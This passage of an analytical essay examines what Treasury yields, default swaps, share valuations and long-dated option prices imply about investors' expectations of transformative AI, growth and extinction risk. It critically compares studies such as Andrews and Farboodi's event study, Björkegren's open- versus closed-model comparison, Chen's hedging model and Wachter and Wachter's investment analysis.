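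The total for extreme outcomes has a different problem. A probability can't fall below zero, so if investors lowered theirs by 2.93 percentage points, they must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 26% per decade. They would have had to believe this in late 2022, before most of them had used a chatbot. At the end of that year, the implied real rate for lending between years ten and thirty was 1.6%, so the rate's other components would have had to add up to −1.3% or less.

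Adding up the releases is doubtful because their windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a simple average over the windows for this calculation, without the regression that separates overlapping releases. The three releases of November 2025 share nearly all of their windows, so a single fall of 0.1 points in those shared days is counted three times and adds 0.3 points to the total. The windows together contain more than twice as many days as the whole period, so multiplying the average by thirty must count much of the movement more than once.

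If each release taught investors that growth would be lower than they had thought, they also kept making the same mistake. They should have learned from the earlier releases, and later ones should have stopped moving yields in one direction. A run of surprises in the same direction is possible over three years, especially in a new field, but it becomes less likely as it gets longer.

The collapse in the last row needs the smallest change in beliefs, because each percentage point added to its yearly chance lowers yields by about three points. The finding about uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it came from a test for an effect that increases with the length of the loan. A constant yearly risk of collapse lowers the rates on all these loans by the same amount, as lower growth would. Andrews and Farboodi mention such disasters as a possible explanation but don't estimate how large the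 risk would have to be. A slightly greater fear of collapse among investors who saw AI advance faster than expected would fit the data at least as well as lower expectations of growth.

### Default swaps, companies and shares

The price of insuring US government debt against default provides some evidence about the rival explanations. It should have fallen if AI news made the government a safer borrower, as Lustig, Kung and Paron propose. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year default swaps on US debt mostly moved no differently around model releases than around random dates.

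This result is weaker evidence against the safer-borrower explanation than it might seem. Lustig and his co-authors expect yields to fall mainly because investors fear inflation less and want a smaller premium for holding long bonds, and a default swap covers neither. Corporate bonds are a better test. If Treasuries had become safer while companies had not, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the faster releases. It narrowed slightly, though not significantly, because corporate yields fell too. The gap did widen around the slower releases. The explanation now has less support, but it isn't ruled out, because AI news could also have made companies look safer, which would hide the effect.

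The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI companies use, also showed no lasting reaction to either kind of release. This fits poorly with Maresca's and Caballero's models, in which yields fall because AI enriches shareholders. If good AI news had that effect, share prices should have risen when yields fell.

A flat share index fits more easily with lower expected growth, since smaller future dividends could cancel the benefit of lower interest rates. But share prices are so volatile that a rise of a few percent could easily go undetected across seventeen releases. Investors may also have expected the gains to go to companies that weren't yet listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of a reaction is therefore some evidence against both models, but it doesn't refute them.

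Trading in Treasuries was no heavier than usual either, so there was no visible rush to place bets when new models came out. This doesn't contradict the fall in yields, because prices can change without much trading if everyone revises their beliefs in the same way.

### How the conclusions changed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) drew bolder conclusions from less data in the study's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*. They studied releases in 2023 and 2024 by five companies, including China's DeepSeek, with 15 dates in the main analysis. Yields fell by just over 0.12 percentage points on average. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that each release had lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.132 percentage points, or 1.98 points in total, and suggested that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic.

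*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a working paper by Andrews and Farboodi, followed in September 2025. Its abstract again linked the falls in yields to lower growth expectations, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. A Marginal Revolution post introducing the paper answered the question in its title with "No". In October, a newspaper article by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, reported that long-term yields had typically fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The article, as reprinted, concluded that investors were "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth".

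By July 2026 the paper no longer drew that conclusion. The later version presents lower expected growth as one possible explanation, alongside models in which yields fall while growth expectations rise, and acknowledges that the data don't show which is right. It still claims that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. In less than a year, the research had come to support an answer much closer to "yes" than to "no", although yields had behaved in much the same way throughout.

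Even the remaining claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A change of 0.049 points in expected growth is about as large as one an investor might make after reading about a tax reform. The response of yields to AI news shows that investors think AI matters for the economy, but not that they expect it to be transformative.

The first version reports a puzzling result that the later one leaves out. If releases bring important news, yields should move more than usual around them, upwards in some cases and downwards in others. Andrews and Farboodi found that the movements were of normal average size and unusual only in their direction, the opposite of what they had expected. This is less puzzling than it sounds, because a consistent fall in yields would have little effect on the average size. If six-week changes in yields have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, adding a fall of 0.12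 points to every release would raise the average size only from about 0.28 to 0.30, a difference too small to detect with 15 dates. The normal average size does confirm that each release accounts for a small part of the movement in yields in the weeks around it.

Comparing the versions also shows how many judgements go into a list of dates. For Grok 1.5, a model from xAI, the date moved from 28 March 2024 in the first version to 15 May in the latest. OpenAI's o1 moved from December 2024 to September, when the company released a preview, and Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December to the following January. Each of these shifts is longer than the three weeks on either side of a release in the shorter windows, so for these models the two versions used largely different weeks. The preferred window changed as well, from 15 days to 30. It is reassuring that yields fell in both versions. (The first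 version's table of p-values for TIPS is less reassuring, as it matches the table for corporate bonds digit for digit, presumably by mistake.)

The 2025 releases come closest to an independent check, because the first version excluded that year, partly to avoid the effects of new American tariffs. Yields fell around the nine faster releases of 2025, as they had in earlier years, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few dates.

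### Open and closed models

Every release in the main sample of the 2026 version is of a closed model, which customers can use only through the company that made it. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run the models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models, the latter from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. His sample runs from November 2022 to August 2025.

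The table gives the changes in Treasury yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, in percentage points.

| Maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.098 | −0.045 | 0.053 |
| 10 years | −0.195 | +0.128 | 0.323 |
| 30 years | −0.176 | +0.128 | 0.304 |

Long-term yields fell around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around open-weight ones. When Björkegren put all the releases together, the two effects largely cancelled and the total was hard to distinguish from zero. This could resolve the problem of the implausible totals. If investors lowered their growth forecasts after closed releases and raised them after open ones, three years of AI news need not have lowered their forecasts overall.

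The difference between the two kinds of release is well supported, with p-values below 0.01 for long bonds. The rise after open-weight releases is less certain. Its p-value is about 0.06 or 0.07, and Björkegren's checks suggest that his method slightly overstates the precision of its estimates. In some of his other tests, the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

Overlapping release windows could exaggerate the contrast between open and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a closed one, two days later, so their windows are almost identical. When a regression divides the same movements between two groups, an estimate that is too low for one group tends to come with one that is too high for the other. However, Björkegren also calculated simple medians for each group separately, without dividing movements between them, and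 found a fall of about 0.1 points for closed models and a rise of about 0.1 points for open ones.

If the contrast is real, it is hard to explain by differences in what the AI can do, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Open-weight models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither difference accounted for the result. Metaculus forecasts of general AI also shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release. The contrast may instead depend on who benefits. A closed model may enrich a few owners, which lowers safe interest rates in Maresca's and Caballero's economic models, while an open one may spread the gains more widely. Björkegren also suggests that open models may allow many more companies to invest in AI. If they borrow to do so, yields would rise.

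Extinction risk could produce the same pattern. Some people in AI consider open-weight models especially dangerous because users can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the models. If investors agreed, an open release would raise yields. But the theory would also have to explain why closed releases lower yields, and investors would have to fear a less capable open model more than the best models.

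The two studies disagree about whether the pace of AI progress matters. Björkegren sorted his releases by whether Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier or later and found no meaningful difference in yields. Among closed models, yields seemed to fall further when forecasts moved earlier, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, bringing it to 44 dates, yields still fell around the faster releases, though less significantly than before.

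Both samples end before 2026, so later releases could help show whether bond yields respond more to the pace of AI progress or to who controls the technology. The most informative releases would be open-weight models that bring forecasts of general AI forward. If yields fall around them, pace matters more, as Andrews and Farboodi's split suggests, and if yields rise, control matters more.

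## What do share and option prices add?

Bond prices fall whether investors expect a boom or extinction, so bond yields don't show which one they expect. Share prices may be more informative, because companies should earn far more in a boom and nothing after extinction. But share prices also depend on how much of the profit will go to the owners of today's shares, and how much those owners will value the money.

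### A boom can push shares either way

Suppose a share index will make one payment, in ten years, of $100 if life goes on as usual. There is also a 10% chance of a boom in which everyone's consumption rises tenfold. Leaving out impatience, the index costs

price = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × (payment in the boom) × 10^(−γ)

The last factor is the value of a dollar in the boom compared with a dollar now. The payment in the boom would be $1,000 if profits grew as fast as the economy. It would be higher if profits became a larger share of income, and lower if new companies took business from those already listed.

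| Payment in the boom | γ = 0.53 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $149 | $110 | $92 |
| $1,000 | $120 | $100 | $91 |
| $300 | $99 | $93 | $90 |

Without the chance of a boom, the index would cost $100. The chance of a boom raises that price by half in one corner of the table and lowers it by a tenth in the opposite corner. The price of a riskless bond that pays $100 falls in every case, to between $90 and $93. A 10% chance of extinction would lower both prices to $90.

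Chow and colleagues used interest rates instead of share prices in 2023 because powerful AI may raise companies' future profits but also raises the rate at which investors discount them. Halperin still makes this kind of objection. Fortune (2026) reports that he disagrees with the view that a spectacular new model should increase demand for computing power and so lift the shares of Nvidia or of the companies that rent out its chips. The flat share prices that Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases are hard to interpret for the same reason.

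*What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* argues that investors who expected a very fast takeoff would surely react strongly somehow, even if Alphabet's shares would be meaningless afterwards. They might, but the reaction needn't show up in a share index. In the middle cell of the table, investors see a 10% chance of becoming ten times richer, yet the index doesn't move.

### High valuations from uncertainty alone

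Investors often judge whether shares are expensive by the price-dividend ratio, the price divided by a year's dividends. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the ratio for the S&P 500 at about 94 in May 2026. If dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, the ratio is roughly

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 5%, the ratio is 33. If investors instead think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, they still expect 5% on average. But the ratio would be 20 in the first case and 100 in the second, so they will pay the average of the two, 60. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, apply this idea to AI companies, whose shares become more valuable as the range of possible futures widens. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives other possible reasons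 for high prices, including low discount rates and buyers who hope to resell at a higher price.

If growth then turns out to be 3%, the ratio drops from 60 to 20 and investors lose two-thirds of their money, even though their forecast was reasonable. A crash would therefore be poor evidence that investors had been foolish. Economists at the European Central Bank also warned in August 2026 that AI shares could fall severely whether the prices were rational or speculative, according to InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026). High prices are also poor evidence that investors expect explosive growth, since even the 7% in this example is far below 30%.

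### Buying AI shares out of fear

The first table is based on the assumption that everyone gets richer in a boom. *Hedging the Singularity*, by Chen, considers an investor who gets poorer. She buys AI shares because they will do well if she loses her income to AI, and her demand raises their price.

In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that has a chance p of happening each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The rest goes to the owners of private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet. The household can't buy this capital, but it can buy listed AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% after. Their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while those of other shares grow to only 1.2 times.

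Marginal utility falls with the fourth power of consumption, so a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the household after a singularity cuts its consumption to 75% of the earlier level (0.75^−4). AI shares pay most after a singularity, when the household most needs the money. The table gives the model's price-dividend ratios. The first row assumes no singularity risk and follows from the model's formula.

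| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 0.5% yearly risk is enough to make AI shares 40% more expensive than others, relative to dividends. An investor with no fear of that risk would pay the same premium if she expected AI dividends to grow about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than other dividends forever. An observer can't tell from the price whether investors fear the risk or expect faster growth. Other shares also become more expensive as the risk rises, because frightened households save more and buy shares with their savings.

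Extinction risk narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares, because shares insure only people who survive. But most of the narrowing in the table comes from how the model divides up the risk. A 20% chance of death makes insurance useless in a fifth of the singularities that the household would want to insure against. Adding a separate 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, while keeping the survivable risk at 0.5%, lowers the ratios only to 15.3 and 11.0. The gap is therefore a poor measure of extinction risk itself.

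The AI agents wrote the body of the paper, and Chen's preface lists other faults in it besides their treatment of consumption after extinction. A proposition about when households would block AI development is false as written because of a mistake in Chen's instructions, and the agents missed relevant research. Neither fault affects the price-dividend ratios, which anyone can recalculate from the model's assumptions.

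At least one real investor says he behaves like Chen's household. In *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, he describes buying long-dated options on the whole share market, partly for some compensation if his skills become worthless. But the wider evidence for the model is limited. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model, but also has a simpler explanation, that technology companies' profits grew faster.

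Returns are a better test of Chen's explanation. People accept a low average return on insurance, so if they hold AI shares as insurance, those shares should return less than others over time. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) instead finds higher returns on shares exposed to AI, including shares in some consumer-facing and capital-heavy companies, though not in emerging markets. This is evidence against Chen's explanation, but not decisive, because a run of unexpectedly good news about AI would also have produced high returns.

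### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter study companies' investment rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts and analysts' estimates for 2026 add up to $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how productive AI must become for this spending to break even.

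In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. The five companies began with about $620 billion of capital, a quarter of which wears out each year. If productivity rises by a factor x, they have to build up to the new level and then replace what wears out over the next three years. Total spending for 2024–27 is $2,452 billion, so

x = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

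AI produced only about 3% of output at the start, so multiplying its productivity by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Total addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 58% |

The spending supports only the first row. The larger figures come from an assumption about the future, since Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the first row could be too high because, as they acknowledge, managers may be too optimistic, and companies competing for the same customers may together build more than those customers need.

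For the years after 2030, they use the S&P 500. A real required return of about 8% and a dividend yield of about 1% imply dividend growth of 7% a year. Since each jump would raise productivity by 169%, a 4% chance of a jump each year would produce that growth. But the 8% includes an assumed 5% premium for the risk of holding shares. With a 3% premium, the chance would be a little under 3%. The calculation also applies the growth of the whole index to the AI sector alone, and part of the growth in dividends per share comes from companies buying back shares.

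High expected growth should raise interest rates, so the spending seems to conflict with bond yields. Setting aside the assumed jumps removes part of the conflict. A one-off 5% gain in GDP would add only about 0.2 percentage points to a thirty-year yield if γ is 1 and consumption rises as much as output.

Wachter and Wachter explain the rest through investors' attitude to risk. The earlier formula for interest rates uses one number, γ, for how much people dislike both risk and uneven consumption over time. Wachter and Wachter's model separates the two, setting the dislike of uneven consumption at 1 and letting the dislike of risk vary. Suppose AI has grown to dominate the economy, and there is a 4% chance each year of a jump that almost doubles consumption.

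| Dislike of risk | Riskless rate without AI | Riskless rate with AI | Extra return on shares without AI | Extra return on shares with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

A one-in-25 chance of a windfall doesn't make an investor who strongly dislikes risk save much less. With her dislike of risk alone set at 3, the riskless rate rises by about half a percentage point. If a single γ of 3 described both attitudes, the same chance would raise it by 3.5 points. Both descriptions of investors are standard, but the spending and the yields are compatible under the first and hard to reconcile under the second. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth could make government debt safer, which might offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise.

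Their two uses of share prices are hard to reconcile, though. In the model behind this table, the price of a claim on all future consumption is always 49.5 times current consumption, whatever the chance of a jump, because higher discount rates exactly cancel the effect of higher growth. But they also infer a 4% chance from the S&P 500, which they can do only by holding the discount rate fixed.

Wachter and Wachter's model also predicts a high average return on AI shares, because its investor is rich when the shares pay off and so demands more to hold them. Chen's investor is poor at that point and accepts a low return. The findings of Borri and colleagues fit Wachter and Wachter's model better.

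### Options on a much higher index

A share price reflects every possible future in a single number, whereas a call option with a very high strike pays only if share prices rise a great deal. *Tail SP 500 Call Options* (Sapphire, 2025), written by a private investor, recommended calls on the S&P 500 with strikes of 10,000 to 12,000 and expiry dates from 2028 to 2030. The index was then at about 6,100.

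The price of the 12,000 call for December 2028 implied a risk-neutral chance of about 1.8% that the index would roughly double in four years. The index had doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods since 1927. This is only weak evidence that the option was cheap, because the 4.3% comes from just four of 93 overlapping periods and risk-neutral probabilities usually understate the actual chance of good outcomes.

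Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, give a correction for an investor whose wealth rises and falls with the market. Each outcome's risk-neutral probability q is multiplied by the market's growth factor R to the power γ, and the results are scaled to add up to one:

true probability = q × R^γ / (sum of q × R^γ over all outcomes)

They use it for crashes, but it also works for booms. If the index either doubles or stays where it is, a risk-neutral chance of 1.8% becomes a true chance of 3.5% with γ at 1, and 6.8% with γ at 2. The historical figure of 4.3% lies between them. The option's price is therefore about what one would expect if traders ignored AI.

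For explosive growth the correction becomes enormous. Sapphire calculated that the 12,000 call would return a hundredfold if the index reached 14,000, which means that it cost about $20. If the index rose tenfold to 61,000, the call would pay $49,000. Even if the whole $20 reflected this one possibility, and a dollar due at the end of 2028 cost 85 cents, the risk-neutral chance would be at most

20 / (0.85 × 49,000) = 0.05%

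| γ | Largest true chance of a tenfold rise by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 32% |

The same $20 option can therefore fit either near-certainty of no boom or a one-in-three chance of one. If investors instead resemble Chen's household, a dollar is worth more to them after the boom, and the true chance is below 0.05%.

These are upper limits because nobody could see how the $20 was divided among outcomes above 12,000. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) lists this missing information and the gap between buying and selling prices as sources of uncertainty about the probabilities implied by index option prices.

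Options on a single company have higher strikes relative to the share price. In mid-2024, with Nvidia at about $124, a call expiring in December 2026 cost $15 with a strike of $275 and $14.50 with a strike of $280. Buying the first and selling the second cost 50 cents and would pay $5 if the share ended above $280. That implies a risk-neutral chance of about 11% that it would, though an error of 10 cents in either option price would change this estimate by about two percentage points. But Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023 without any transformation of living standards, so another doubling wouldn't require one.

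A single company can also gain at its rivals' expense. Moontower's *the singularity trade* (2026) considers the extreme case in which one company achieves a singularity and absorbs the business of all the others. Its shares could soar while the index rose much less. In late May 2026, options that pay off when a Nasdaq-100 fund rises were becoming more expensive relative to options that pay off when it falls. This shows growing demand for bets on large gains, but it doesn't show that traders expected the whole economy to grow much faster.

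Large individual trades are even less informative. Bloomberg's *Trader Bets $21 Million on a 30% S&P 500 Rally* (2025) reported that in October 2025, with the index near 6,900, one trader spent $20.9 million on calls that would pay if it passed 9,000 by December 2026. Someone else sold those calls at the same price. Even the buyer may not have expected the index to reach 9,000, because calls gain value whenever traders start to expect larger swings. One call that Sapphire discussed, with a strike of 10,000 and expiry in December 2029, was trading at around $170. It would have been worth about $370 if traders' estimate of yearly volatility had risen from 15% to 20%, even with the index unchanged.

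### When the exchange doesn't settle

Option prices can reflect only futures in which the holder gets paid. For options traded on American exchanges, a clearing house covers the losses if a seller goes bankrupt. But whoever sold the 12,000 call for $20 would owe 2,450 times that amount after a tenfold rise, and if many sellers failed at once, the clearing house might fail too. Buyers who worry about this will pay less, so option prices will understate the chances of the largest booms the most.

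The distribution inferred from option prices omits extinction. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of a boom before an option expires and think that half of such booms would kill everyone by then. An analyst estimates the chance of a boom by dividing the price of a dollar paid in the boom by the price of a riskless bond. Both prices exclude the futures in which everyone is dead, so if a dollar is worth the same to investors in all the other futures, she gets 5/95, or 5.3%. If every boom were fatal, her estimate would be zero.

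The chance of extinction cancels out of the probabilities that an analyst calculates from option prices, as it does from the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices. Those probabilities therefore add up to 100% across only the futures in which markets still pay.
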